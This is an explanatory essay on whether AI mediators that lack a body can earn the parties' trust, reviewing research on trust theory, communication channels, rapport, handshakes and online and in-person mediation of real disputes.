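# Can AI mediators without a body earn the trust that human mediators build in person?

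## What does a mediator do, and what does it mean to trust one?

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. Courts send divorcing parents to mediators, labour agencies use them for workplace complaints, and diplomats mediate in wars. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) describe the mediator as an impartial outsider who helps the two sides talk and bargain, and who "promotes voluntary decision making" by them.

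In a negotiation, the two sides deal with each other directly. A judge imposes a ruling on them. An arbitrator also rules, usually in private and because the parties agreed beforehand to accept the result. Mediation is voluntary, so the mediator cannot impose a settlement and either side can refuse one. Under the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), mediators must tell the parties that they may turn down any proposal, including the mediator's own.

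Software has begun to mediate disputes. In Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a language model read a typed dispute as it unfolded and scored, from one to ten, how much it needed an intervention. When the score was above seven, a larger model wrote a message to both sides. This kind of mediator has no face or voice and isn't physically present. Whether people can trust it as they trust a person in the room depends first on what a mediator needs their trust for.

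Suppose Dana has moved out of her flat and wants her full $1,800 deposit back, but her landlord, Reyes, refuses to return any of it because the floor is scratched. These demands are their positions, and the reasons behind them are their interests. Dana needs cash by Friday for the deposit on her next flat, and Reyes is selling the building and wants no open claim against it when the buyer's lawyers check. If they argue only about positions, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Discussing their interests lets them trade quick payment for a quick end to the claim, which can leave both better off than simply splitting the deposit. Researchers call this extra value joint gains.

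Neither wants the other to know, because Reyes could use Dana's hurry to push her into a worse deal, and she could use the sale against him. So mediators commonly combine joint sessions with private ones, called caucuses, where the mediator talks with one side alone and keeps what it reveals confidential.

Mediators differ over how far to go from there. In 1996 the law professor Leonard Riskin published a grid of mediators' approaches with two scales. The first runs from a narrow concern with positions to a broad concern with interests, as the law firm Watt Tieder describes it in *Mediation Uncompromised*. The second runs from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator helps Dana and Reyes talk and work out terms themselves. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *A Mediator's Style Can Make a Difference* defines an evaluative mediator as one who offers an opinion of the case, suggests an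 outcome or predicts what a court would do.

Kovach and Love argued in *Mapping Mediation* (1998) that nobody should call a neutral's evaluation "mediation", though they granted that mixed processes can be useful. *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a blog post published by Wolters Kluwer, argues that the labels "facilitative" and "evaluative" are misleading when mediators treat them as rival models. Many mediators both facilitate and evaluate, and the order may matter for trust. Welsh and Schneider (2013), writing about disputes between foreign investors and states, recommended starting facilitatively because that makes the parties more likely to build trust and exchange information about their interests.

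### Trust and trustworthiness

Writers on mediation often borrow their definition of trust from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Because trust in this sense requires vulnerability, neither cooperation nor predictability is enough to show it. People can cooperate with someone they distrust when a boss or a contract would punish betrayal, since they then risk little. They can also find someone predictable without trusting them. In the paper's example, a superior always "shoots the messenger", so everyone knows what will happen and nobody brings bad news. A program's consistent behavior is therefore not, by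 itself, a reason to confide in it.

Mayer and colleagues also meant their definition of trust for a relationship with an identifiable party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. A disputant may not see an AI mediator as having a will, or may be unsure whether the party to be trusted is the program, the company that built it or the court that supplied it.

Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness, the quality that makes someone deserve trust, into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, so an excellent engineer may be a poor choice to calm an angry client. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Each can vary independently, and too little of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity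 matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from reputation, and that benevolence matters more as people get to know each other. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most when they have no other information about the person.

What do parties look for in a mediator? Jean Poitras, who studies conflict management at the Montréal business school HEC, asked them in a 2009 article. As the mediator Arthur Pressman recounts in *The Importance of Trust in the Mediator*, the team studied questionnaires from parties to 105 Canadian employment mediations, conducted by 36 trained, full-time mediators. Five things came up as reasons for trusting the mediator or not:

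- mastery of the process
- explanation of the process
- warmth and consideration
- chemistry with the parties
- lack of bias toward either side

Mastery and explanation fit fairly easily under ability, warmth under benevolence, and lack of bias under integrity. Chemistry is harder to place because it describes a match between particular people. It is also the item for which a program has the least obvious substitute.

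Warmth and impartiality can conflict, because if a mediator sympathises with Dana in front of Reyes, he may think the mediator is biased. Poitras's *The strategic use of caucus to facilitate parties' trust in mediators* (2013) tested a remedy with 24 mediators at Quebec's labour standards commission. They learned to be strictly even-handed in the opening joint session, then show empathy in a short private session with each side. Before the training, parties' trust ratings followed their ratings of the mediator's impartiality about twice as closely as their ratings of empathy. Afterwards, trust followed empathy more than three times as closely as impartiality. The average level of trust did not change.

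Private sessions may make empathy matter more to trust, or they may simply hide from each side behaviour that might have looked unfair. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same people also rated empathy, impartiality and trust on one form, so a general liking for the mediator could have raised all three scores, a bias that Poitras acknowledged.

### Three ways of relying on a mediator

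Back to the deposit. Dana and Reyes have stopped talking in one room, and the mediator goes between them.

In her private session, Dana tells the mediator that she would take $1,000 if it came by Friday. If Reyes learns this, he will offer $1,000 and nothing more. With Reyes's permission, the mediator then tells Dana that Reyes has a contractor's estimate of $700 for the floor and will go to court before he returns the full deposit. Dana has not seen the estimate. If the report is false, or the mediator has exaggerated it to get her to settle, she gives up money for no reason. Finally, the mediator proposes that Reyes pay $1,300 by Friday and that Dana drop her claim the same day. If she signs, she gives up her chance in court based on a figure that someone else chose.

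Disclosure, belief and acceptance are three separate acts of reliance, and mediators' professional rules protect each of them. Under the 2005 *Model Standards*, a mediator may not pass on what someone revealed in a private session without that person's consent, and may not knowingly misrepresent a material fact. To protect acceptance, the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts forbids mediators to pressure parties into settling or to take a fee that depends on the result.

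The acts depend on different parts of trustworthiness. Disclosure depends mostly on integrity, since Dana has to trust the mediator to keep quiet. Belief depends on integrity and some ability, because an honest mediator may have misunderstood Reyes. It also depends on what the mediator stands to gain if Dana believes the report. Acceptance requires Dana to think that the mediator knows what such claims are worth and cares how she fares as well as whether the case closes. An evaluative mediator openly asks for this last kind of reliance, but a purely facilitative one seldom does.

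A party can do one of these without the others. Dana might reveal nothing, discount every report from the other room and still sign because a friend who is a lawyer told her that $1,300 was a good result. She would have accepted the proposal with hardly any trust in the mediator.

None of this requires Dana to trust Reyes. Davis and Gadlin (1988), in *Mediators Gain Trust the Old-Fashioned Way*, distinguished a party's trust in the mediator from its trust in the mediation process, in its own ability to negotiate and in the other side. *Building Trust in Peace Mediation*, an evidence review from the United States Institute of Peace, likewise separates the trust that warring parties place in mediators from the trust they place in each other. A mediator is most useful when the parties trust the mediator but not each other. Dana may think Reyes a liar and still do business with him through someone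 she believes, and a clause in the agreement charging him interest for late payment can cover part of the remaining risk. Exon and Lee (2019), in *Building Trust Online*, call this kind of reliance on penalties and rewards "calculus-based trust" and note that it is possible between strangers.

### Four meanings of "disembodied"

Calling an AI mediator disembodied conflates four conditions. The mediator may be absent from the room, it may communicate only in text, it may not be human, or there may be no person or institution accountable for a leaked secret or a bad settlement. The table compares four kinds of mediator.

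| Mediator | Physically absent | Text only | Not human | Nobody accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human typing in a chat | Yes | Yes | No | Usually no |
| Human on video | Yes | No | No | Usually no |
| Chatbot | Yes | Usually | Yes | Depends on who runs it |
| Robot in the room | No | No | Yes | Depends on who runs it |

The text-only column is one end of a scale. Exon and Lee contrast email, which carries no voice or facial expression, with meeting in person, and place video somewhere between the two. Video also varies, since an ordinary call shows a head and shoulders through a fixed camera, while the telepresence rooms they used have cameras that follow the speaker and lighting that helps people make eye contact.

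Being human does not make a mediator accountable. An anonymous volunteer who mediates quarrels on an internet forum may not be accountable to anyone, while a chatbot can have a named professional responsible for it. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts treats AI as a tool that a mediator uses and remains responsible for using competently. A chatbot that mediates alone fits the existing rules less well. The *Uniform Mediation Act* in the Illinois Compiled Statutes, for instance, defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation".

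These distinctions matter when interpreting experiments, because someone who trusts a chatbot less than a person across the table may be reacting to any of the four conditions. Hale and Gratch had their AI mediator and their human mediators type into the same chat window, so the room and the channel cannot explain any difference between the two. Skill can still explain a difference, because the human mediators were novices recruited online.

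### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust in a mediator is to ask the parties. Poitras asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, how much they agreed that they felt very confident in the mediator and could trust the mediator completely. The average was 5.34, which leaves little room to tell a good mediator from an excellent one. Whom researchers ask also matters. The Resolution Systems Institute, which follows research on court mediation, describes a 2019 study of family mediation in which 31 mediators and 54 parties had differing views of what builds trust.

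Researchers can instead measure what people do, which is closer to the three acts. They can record how much parties disclose, though parties who say more are not always being more candid. Poitras cites earlier work in which parties gave more information in private sessions but also made more exaggerated complaints about the other side. Researchers can also count how often parties accept the mediator's proposals, but parties may accept a sound proposal on its merits, as Dana's lawyer friend showed.

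Most studies of mediation count settlements, but a high settlement rate does not always mean high trust. According to Pressman's *The Importance of Trust in the Mediator*, only about 56% of parties in Poitras's 2009 sample reported above-average trust in the mediator, yet about 82% of cases settled. In the later Quebec study, trust ratings had no significant correlation with whether a case settled. After the training, cases that settled took about 129 minutes, down from about 150, while the settlement rate stayed roughly the same. Poitras suggests that once parties trust the mediator enough, more trust may not produce more agreements. But nearly everyone in the sample trusted the mediator, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

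People also settle for reasons unrelated to the mediator, such as legal fees, fatigue or a deadline. Experiments add their own incentives to settle. Hale and Gratch judged outcomes partly by the rate of impasse and by points for how much each side got of what it had said it wanted. But participants who walked away earned no bonus, so they had a reason to agree whatever they thought of the mediator.

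## What does meeting in person add to trust?

Questionnaires and settlement counts are weak measures of trust, so many researchers instead use social dilemmas, games in which a group does best if everyone cooperates but each player can gain by not cooperating. Players who put money into the common pot make themselves vulnerable, which is what Mayer and colleagues mean by trust. Most of the evidence on whether trust requires meeting in person comes from these games and from mock negotiations. Both measure trust between counterparts such as Dana and Reyes, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust in a mediator.

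### One game over four channels

Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, put 198 strangers into groups of three for a 30-round game. Each player had 30 tokens per round. Tokens that a player invested alone doubled. Tokens invested with the group tripled, but the three players split the total equally. If all three invested everything with the group, each ended the round with 90. If one invested everything alone instead, that player ended with 120 and the others with 60 each. The researchers gave the top earner a bonus every five rounds, which made investing alone even more tempting.

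Every five rounds the players stopped to talk face to face, by video, on a three-way phone call or in a text chat. They could discuss the game but not chat socially. The text groups earned significantly less than each of the other three kinds of group. Total earnings in the video and phone groups did not differ significantly from those of the groups that met in person.

Groups that met in person cooperated at a high level from their first discussion onward, while video and phone groups only approached that level over the rounds, a pattern that Bos and colleagues call delayed trust. They also describe fragile trust, in which cooperation fell further in the video and phone groups than in the groups that had met when someone broke the agreement between discussions and the others retaliated.

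The video link was elaborate and preserved eye contact, while the phones were cheap conference sets, yet the two did almost equally well. In this game, hearing a voice helped a great deal, and seeing a face on a screen added nothing that the researchers could detect. The game tested one worry, that a partner will profit by cheating. Bos and colleagues point out that people at work need other kinds of trust too, such as trust that a colleague is competent. A mediator has no stake in the outcome, so parties should worry less about being cheated by the mediator than by the other side, though a mediator can still leak a secret.

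Later work suggests that text may not always be a handicap. *The Role of Digital Channels in Predicting Objective and Subjective Negotiation Outcomes* (Raveendhran, Kim and Ryu, 2022) compared video with live text in two preregistered experiments. Video did not significantly improve objective outcomes, and its benefit may lie mainly in how negotiators perceive the exchange. By 2022, people had also had twenty more years of practice at typing to each other. The experiments had no face-to-face condition, so they don't show what meeting in person would have added.

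### Does the first contact have to be in person?

If trust formed in a meeting lasts, people might need to meet only once. Rocco (1996), in *Cooperative Efforts in Electronic Contexts*, tested this with groups of six, who played a social dilemma for 28 rounds and stopped three times to talk. Three groups talked around a table, six used an email list, and three used email after doing a team-building exercise in person the day before.

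The groups that talked face to face cooperated until the end. In the email-only groups, one or two members would break each agreement, others would follow, and some groups finally agreed to stop cooperating. The email-only groups understood the game, but their members had no confidence that the others would stick to the plan. These groups compared more ideas and found the best strategy in their first discussion, while the face-to-face groups let a few talkers dominate and settled on the first proposal. The groups that had met in person before using email cooperated from their second email discussion onward, and wrote about "us" and "our interest".

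Rocco concluded that trust can transfer from a meeting to email, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 12 groups. No group did the team-building exercise by email, so the exercise may have mattered more than the meeting.

Morris, Nadler and colleagues (2000), in *Schmooze or Lose*, found that a phone call can provide some of the benefits of meeting in person. They first compared email negotiations with face-to-face ones and found that email mostly suppressed the personal chat that helps negotiators build rapport. In a second experiment, half of the pairs had a short phone conversation about anything but business before negotiating by email. Those pairs planned to cooperate from the outset, got better financial results and got on better. This held mainly for pairs of a man and a woman, so the finding may not generalize. Still, these pairs never met, so at least part of the value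 of a first meeting seems to come from small talk, which people can have at a distance.

### Rapport and the sight of a face

*Rapport in Conflict Resolution* (Drolet and Morris, 2000) tested the effect of seeing the other negotiator, separately from speech. In pairs, 134 business students played management and union in a strike. They negotiated without speaking, by putting written wage offers on a table each simulated day. After the second day, each further day of strike cost both sides money. Some pairs faced each other, while others sat side by side and were told not to look at each other. Pairs who faced each other settled after 8.2 days on average, compared with 12.9 for the rest. Both groups settled at about the same wage, so the faster settlements were not simply a result of management or the union giving in.

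All the students were in the same room and used the same slips of paper, which rules out most other explanations. The remaining one is that the researchers told the side-by-side pairs they had to avoid looking at each other to simulate a real strike, which may have made the talks feel more hostile.

In their second experiment, 21 pairs of students who had never met chatted for a few minutes about good experiences at Stanford, either in person or over an intercom, without knowing that a game would follow. They then went to separate rooms and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person social dilemma. Both players cooperated in seven of the 11 pairs who had met in person (64%) and in two of the 10 pairs who had used the intercom (20%).

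Drolet and Morris attribute the gap to rapport, a state of mutual interest and good feeling that arises as two people's expressions and movements become coordinated. They measured it by asking the students and by having two judges watch silent video of the conversations and rate how closely postures, gestures and faces matched. Rapport was higher in the pairs who had met, and it statistically accounted for their extra cooperation, while how cheerful each person looked did not.

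Students who had met took a bigger risk on their partners than the intercom students did, but they did not rate them as significantly more trustworthy and were no surer of their predictions about them. The study had so few pairs that it could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. If the result is right, meeting can raise trust without giving people a better reason for it.

A similar kind of matching also happens in text. In *Linguistic Mimicry and Trust in Text-Based CMC* (Scissors, Gill and Gergle, 2008), 26 pairs played an investment game and chatted by instant message between rounds. Within a chat session, pairs who trusted each other more also repeated each other's words more. This correlation doesn't show whether repeating words builds trust or whether people who already trust each other start to sound alike.

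### What a handshake adds

A handshake is a small part of a meeting that researchers can add or leave out. Schroeder, Risen and colleagues (2018), in *Handshaking Promotes Deal-Making by Signaling Cooperative Intent*, ran a mock job negotiation with 60 pairs. An experimenter told half of them that it was customary to shake hands first. The candidate cared more about salary and the boss cared more about the start date, so both could gain from a trade. Pairs who shook hands earned 84.2 joint points out of a possible 88, against 82.0 for the others. The gain was small because nearly everyone did well. Behaviour changed more, as pairs who shook hands were more open about which issue mattered most to them and told about half as many lies. Mediators also ask each side to say what it really wants, in a private session.

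In another of their experiments, 120 pairs played a six-round prisoner's dilemma. Of the people who had shaken hands, 51% cheated at least once, compared with 68% of those who had not. The handshake cut cheating from 65% to 35% when the researchers paid players for the pair's combined score, but it made no significant difference when they paid players for beating their partner.

Schroeder and colleagues also found the effect when participants touched no one. They told people online that their future partner had either shaken a third person's hand or avoided doing so. Of those who read about the handshake, 21% chose to cheat the partner, compared with 49% of those who read that the partner had avoided it. When the partner had also mentioned feeling sick and possibly contagious, the figures were 29% and 31%. Participants took the handshake as evidence of the partner's intentions, even though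 they had only read about it.

The claim that handshakes improve real negotiations now rests on data that nobody can recheck. Francesca Gino, one of the handshake paper's four authors, supplied its last experiment, in which executives who shook hands lied less. Harvard investigators later concluded that she had committed misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her three co-authors audited the paper and reported the results in *Paper #31* of Many Co-Authors, a project in which people who had published with Gino disclosed where their data came from. They had never held the raw data for her experiment, though they saw no obvious problem in the cleaned file she had sent. They also could not find the raw data for the job negotiation or the six-round game. They corrected an online survey about handshakes and repeated it with 901 people, and its results held up. But nobody shook hands in that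 survey, so it supports only the claim that people see a handshake as a good sign.

### The cost of turning up

People may also trust those who meet them because meeting takes effort. Drolet and Morris mention diplomats and executives who cross the world and put up with jet lag for a short conversation. Schroeder and colleagues recall that officials spent months arranging a 2014 handshake between Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, and China's president, Xi Jinping. Someone with no interest in a settlement would be unlikely to go to such trouble, so the other side can take the effort as a sign of interest.

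None of the experiments above could detect this effect. The researchers chose the channel and paid or recruited people to attend, so participants' presence in the room was no evidence of their intentions. Laboratory studies may therefore understate how much a voluntary meeting adds to trust between parties. A mediator's presence is a weaker signal, because most mediators are paid to be there. Software can be available at any hour at almost no cost, so its presence is hardly a signal.

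### When seeing each other makes things worse

On average, negotiators who meet are less hostile and earn more than negotiators who deal at a distance, but in some cases the effect is reversed. In *Communication Orientation Model* (2012), Roderick Swaab and three colleagues pooled the experiments on negotiation and group decisions and sorted them by how willing people were to cooperate at the start. Being able to see and hear each other improved results for people with no particular attitude to each other, made no difference for people who already meant to cooperate, and worsened results for people who did not want to cooperate.

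Kellogg Insight's *Sight Over Sound* (2011), an account of this research from the business school where three of the four authors worked, explains that the channels intensify whatever feelings are already there. Strangers use tone and expression to learn about each other and build enough trust to share information. People with a history of hostility use them to attack and defend. Drolet and Morris describe older experiments that fit this, in which bargainers told to compete did worse when they could see each other than when a barrier separated them. Those separated by the barrier studied their notes and worked on the problem, while those face to face tried tactics such as staring the other person down.

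Swaab et al. (2008) found that pairs of women who were strangers reached better agreements when they could see each other. The paper also cites earlier work in which men understood others better without visual contact. *Does Justice Need to be in the Eyes of Both Beholders*, a study of 199 pairs by Kleshinski, Wilson and colleagues, found that a shared sense of fair treatment reduced conflict when people negotiated in person but not when they negotiated virtually.

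Parties to a dispute are usually angry, which puts Dana and Reyes in the group that does worse when they can see and hear each other. For tense talks, Kellogg Insight advises restricting communication between the parties and bringing in a mediator. Dana and the mediator are strangers with no quarrel, and seeing and hearing each other helps such people. If the pattern carries over to mediation, which the pooled studies did not cover, the best arrangement would keep Dana and Reyes apart and let the mediator meet each of them in person. Caucuses already work much like this. A mediator who types to both sides in one shared chat would lose some of the benefit of meeting each party, but may gain something by keeping them out of each other's sight.

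### Are people right about the people they meet?

More trust is an improvement only if the other person deserves it, and much trust has little to do with the other person. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2017), in *What are the determinants of interpersonal trust in dyadic negotiations*, pooled 25 studies and found evidence that the truster's own attributes and attributes the two negotiators share both influence trust. People may trust the other negotiator because they are generally trusting, or because the two are alike.

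In *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange* (2012), David DeSteno and colleagues tested whether people judge a stranger's trustworthiness more accurately in person. Strangers talked for a few minutes, either in person or by web chat. Each then decided how much money to share with the other and predicted how much the other would share. Those who had met in person predicted more accurately. Touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away were together associated with selfish choices, though none of these movements was informative alone.

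They then had a robot make the same movements during a conversation. People who saw the movements trusted the robot less and shared less with it, though it had no selfish plan. So the cues that help people judge each other more accurately also affect trust when there is no intention behind them, and anyone who can control the cues can exploit that.

Research on lying gives less support for meeting in person. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who had judged whether others were lying. Participants were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. They also tended to believe whoever they were talking to.

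These results can both be true because the tasks differ. DeSteno's participants predicted how generous a stranger would be, while Bond and DePaulo's judges decided whether a statement was a lie. Deciding whether a mediator is the sort of person who keeps a confidence is more like the first task, so a meeting may help Dana a little. Deciding whether Reyes really has a $700 estimate for the floor is like the second, so watching a face will do little to help her. Asking for a copy of the estimate would help much more, and she can do that by email.

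Rapport can even make people less honest. *The Dark Side of Rapport* reports three experiments on negotiations in which the two sides' core needs conflicted, so they could reach a deal only if someone lied or otherwise misbehaved. Negotiators with high rapport were more likely to do this, including when their rapport came from meeting face to face instead of using computers. In Schroeder's job negotiation, where an honest deal was available, negotiators who shook hands lied less. Perhaps rapport mostly makes people want a deal, and whether they stay honest depends on whether honesty will get them one. That would be a problem for mediation, where parties often reach a point at which no deal seems possible.

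### Can leaders read each other's intentions?

In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), the political scientist Marcus Holmes argues that meeting in person helps leaders understand each other's intentions. States otherwise struggle to do this, because leaders can lie and the same army can defend or attack. Holmes draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. He argues that people understand each other's intentions by simulating them in this way. One of his main examples is the series of summits between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that began in 1985, which he credits with convincing each man that the other was sincere.

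The neuroscience is contested. Gregory Hickok argued in *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014) that the cells do not explain how people understand actions. Holmes could drop mirror neurons from his argument and still claim that meetings reveal intentions, since DeSteno's experiment supports a modest version of that claim without them. But sharing a few dollars with a stranger is very different from a summit, where both leaders have prepared for weeks and at least one may be a practised liar.

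Meeting in person can also lead to misplaced trust. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but still judged him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". By Chamberlain's own account, he noticed the warning signs, and the conversation led him to discount them. Hitler broke his word within six months by occupying Prague.

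Gorbachev's actions could also explain why Reagan trusted him. Gorbachev did things that a leader planning an attack would avoid, such as announcing in 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops. These acts would have reassured even someone who had never met him. Reagan liked Gorbachev, but he was fond of the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and the missile treaty they signed in 1987 gave each side the right to send inspectors to the other's bases.

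## Do people trust a human mediator they meet only online?

Most of the evidence on meeting in person concerns trust between the two sides, but several researchers have measured the parties' trust in the mediator. They kept the mediator human and changed only how people communicated, so their results show how distance and the communication channel affect trust, apart from how people react to a machine.

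*@ Face Value* (Ebner and Thompson, 2014) explains why distance might worry a mediator. Mediators can't impose a result, so they depend mostly on the parties' trust. Noam Ebner, who studies negotiation and online dispute resolution, treats trusting someone as a bet that they will cooperate in return. That bet is awkward in mediation because Dana takes a risk when she puts off going to court and tells the mediator what she would accept, but only Reyes, the other party, can make the risk worthwhile.

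Ebner and Thompson cite a survey on how mediators win trust. Mediators mostly credited empathic listening, while parties emphasised friendliness, neutrality, keeping confidences and good preparation. A mediator can prepare well and keep confidences at any distance, but listening is harder to show over a webcam. The camera sits above the image of the party's face, so a mediator who looks at that face appears to the party to be looking slightly away.

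### The same mediator in the room and on a screen

Exon and Lee ran 31 mock mediations at the University of La Verne in California. In each, one party sat with the mediator while the other joined by telepresence, usually from a campus about ten miles away. Students played two friends in a lawsuit over injuries from a fall caused by one friend's dog. The same experienced mediator handled every session, so differences between mediators cannot explain the results. The students knew the study was about distance mediation, but not that it was about trust.

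Afterwards, they rated from one to five how strongly they agreed that they could trust the mediator. The average was 4.79 for the 29 in the room and 4.90 for the 30 on video. A gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time if the setting made no difference (p = .26). Exon and Lee concluded that parties were equally likely to trust the mediator in both settings.

The sample is too small to establish that. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. With groups of 29 and 30, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about 2.8 × √(1/29 + 1/30), or 0.73 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.5 standard deviations medium and 0.8 large, and a study of this size would miss a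 medium difference about half the time.

The question also left little room for a difference to show. Fifty of the 59 students gave the mediator the top mark, and the other nine gave the next one down. Judging by the averages, six of those nine were in the room and three were on video, so the comparison depends on a handful of answers. Exon and Lee acknowledge this "ceiling effect", in which a scale stops too low to separate people who trust someone a good deal from people who trust them completely. The small gap favoured video, so a large advantage for meeting in person looks unlikely with this mediator, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

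The students had also scored below the midpoint on a questionnaire about how far they trust people in general. Their scores made no difference to how much they trusted the mediator, though the more distrustful half rated him as slightly more trustworthy. Exon and Lee suspect this odd result arose by chance, which is plausible because they ran a dozen such comparisons.

The participants had nothing to lose by confiding in the mediator. A student pretending to have a broken leg risks neither money nor a friendship, so the vulnerability that defines trust is mostly missing. *Do Parties Trust Mediators When They're Not in the Same Room?* (Shack, 2019) adds that the result might not hold for ordinary webcams, text, less experienced mediators or real disputes.

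The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Zoom Mediations And "Trust* applies the finding more broadly, to "Zoom-type mediations", but telepresence rooms support eye contact better than ordinary webcams do, which may affect trust. Exon and Lee describe an experiment by David Nguyen and John Canny in which groups played an investment game in person or over one of two kinds of video. People cooperated less over ordinary video than in person, but about as much when the video system let them see whom each speaker was looking at.

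### When the mediator can only type

In a text chat, people can neither see nor hear the mediator. Researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands compared mediation in person with mediation by live text chat. Each of 80 students played one side of a quarrel between neighbours, and someone the researchers had trained played the other. A certified professional and two mediators with shorter training ran the sessions.

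On a seven-point scale, students rated the mediator's trustworthiness at 6.23 in person and 5.76 in the chat. This gap of about 0.65 standard deviations is statistically significant. A study as small as Exon and Lee's would fail to detect a gap of that size about three times in ten.

The students also found the mediator more professional in person but equally impartial in both settings. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, typing seems to have lowered the mediator's perceived ability more than their perceived integrity. That is encouraging for the private session, where integrity matters most.

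This result may understate how much trust a mediator can earn by text. The experimenters ended sessions after about half an hour, and people type more slowly than they speak, so students in the chat probably exchanged less with the mediator. Students at the table also met the other neighbour in person, and their trust in that person rose by 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 points in the chat. Some of that goodwill may have raised their ratings of the mediator. The chat mediator's 5.76 out of seven is still a high score for someone the students never saw or heard.

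In another study, supervisors and their subordinates differed significantly in how much they trusted the mediator when the whole mediation took place in person, but not when online tools supported part of it. The researchers concluded that the weaker party in particular seems to benefit from the online tools. Each comparison involved fewer than 60 people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Text also changes how the parties treat each other. The best evidence comes from SquareTrade, a company that handled complaints between eBay buyers and sellers in the early 2000s. Ray Friedman and colleagues examined its disputes in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (2004). When one side wrote angrily, the case was less likely to settle, partly because the other side wrote back angrily. Anger reduced the chance of settlement less when the recipient was in a weak position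 and could not risk retaliating.

*Sticks and Stones* (2007), by Jeanne Brett and colleagues, examined wording more closely in 386 eBay disputes. Settlement was less likely when people expressed negative emotions or gave orders, and more likely when they explained what had gone wrong. The words may not have caused the result, since people with hopeless disputes may write more angrily. If the words did matter, a mediator who carries written messages between the parties can soften their wording, which is hard to do in a joint meeting. "He's a thief who invented that scratch" can reach Reyes as "Dana disputes the damage to the floor". Neither study measured trust in a mediator.

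### Video and in-person mediation in real disputes

If the negotiation research carries over to mediation, hostile parties should do best when they stay apart and the mediator meets each of them in person. A randomised trial in Washington, DC, came close to testing that arrangement.

The parents in the trial were separating or divorcing, and one or both had reported so much violence from the other that court staff thought a joint session inappropriate. According to *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*, the researchers randomly sent 67 cases back to ordinary litigation, 64 to "shuttle" mediation and 65 to video mediation. Shack (2021) describes both kinds of mediation in *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence, Shuttle and Videoconference*. The parents sat in separate rooms of the same building. In shuttle mediation, the mediator walked between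 the rooms and met each parent in person, and the parents never saw or spoke to each other. In video mediation, the mediator sat in a third room and all three talked on screen, with breaks to check that each parent was willing to go on.

Parents reached agreement in 43% of the shuttle cases and 22% of the video cases. The two groups felt equally safe and equally satisfied with the process, and both felt safer and more satisfied than parents who went back to court. Since equally satisfied parents can evidently settle at very different rates, neither satisfaction nor settlement is a reliable stand-in for trust.

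The result fits the prediction, but the two formats differed in more than the mediator's presence. The video parents could also see and hear each other, and that alone may have led to more arguments. Mediators spoke privately by video with one or both parents in 72% of the video cases, often because someone was behaving badly. Mediators also thought video was appropriate for 78% of the cases they handled that way, compared with 90% for shuttle mediation, and they may give up sooner on a method they doubt. A clean test would have the mediator shuttle between the parents by video, which the researchers suggested studying.

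Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues also followed the parents for a year. In *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* (2021), they found no difference in satisfaction, but parents in the video group had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those in the shuttle group. People who fear each other may do better in separate rooms than on a shared video call.

The evidence from workplace disputes is more favourable to video mediation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that handles complaints of discrimination at work, moved all its mediation online in March 2020. McDermott and Obar (2022), in *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Mediation Participants Experience in Online Mediation*, surveyed workers who had complained, their employers and both sides' representatives. The procedures seemed fair to 86% of workers and 94% of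 employers, and 92% of workers and 98% of employers said they would use the service again. Only 60% of workers and 72% of employers were happy with the outcome, so many people would use the service again even though they were not happy with what they got.

Nearly 70% of participants said they would prefer to meet online next time, and 13% in person. The reasons for preferring online included convenience, cost and, for some, the safety of not sharing a room with the other side. A worker who accuses a manager of harassment might well confide more in a mediator from home.

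In *Online Mediation Participant Experience at the Equal Employment* (McDermott and Obar, 2023), ratings of online mediation were similar to or higher than those in a 2000 survey of in-person mediation, but not quite as high as those in the agency's own in-person surveys from 2018 and 2019. The later surveys are probably the fairer comparison because they are closer in time, though the pandemic may have affected people's answers in 2021. Only a little over half of those surveyed responded, and people who disliked the process may have been less inclined to reply. The 2021 survey asked about the mediator's neutrality, which is one part of trustworthiness, but trust itself is not among its six main measures.

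Lawyers seem to see little difference between online and in-person mediation. The 174 employment attorneys surveyed for *What Matters to Employment Attorneys When Considering Online or In-Person Mediation?* (2023) rated the two about the same on settlement rates and amounts. But lawyers have met many mediators and may choose one they already trust. A client whose lawyer vouches for the mediator has less need to judge the mediator from facial expressions.

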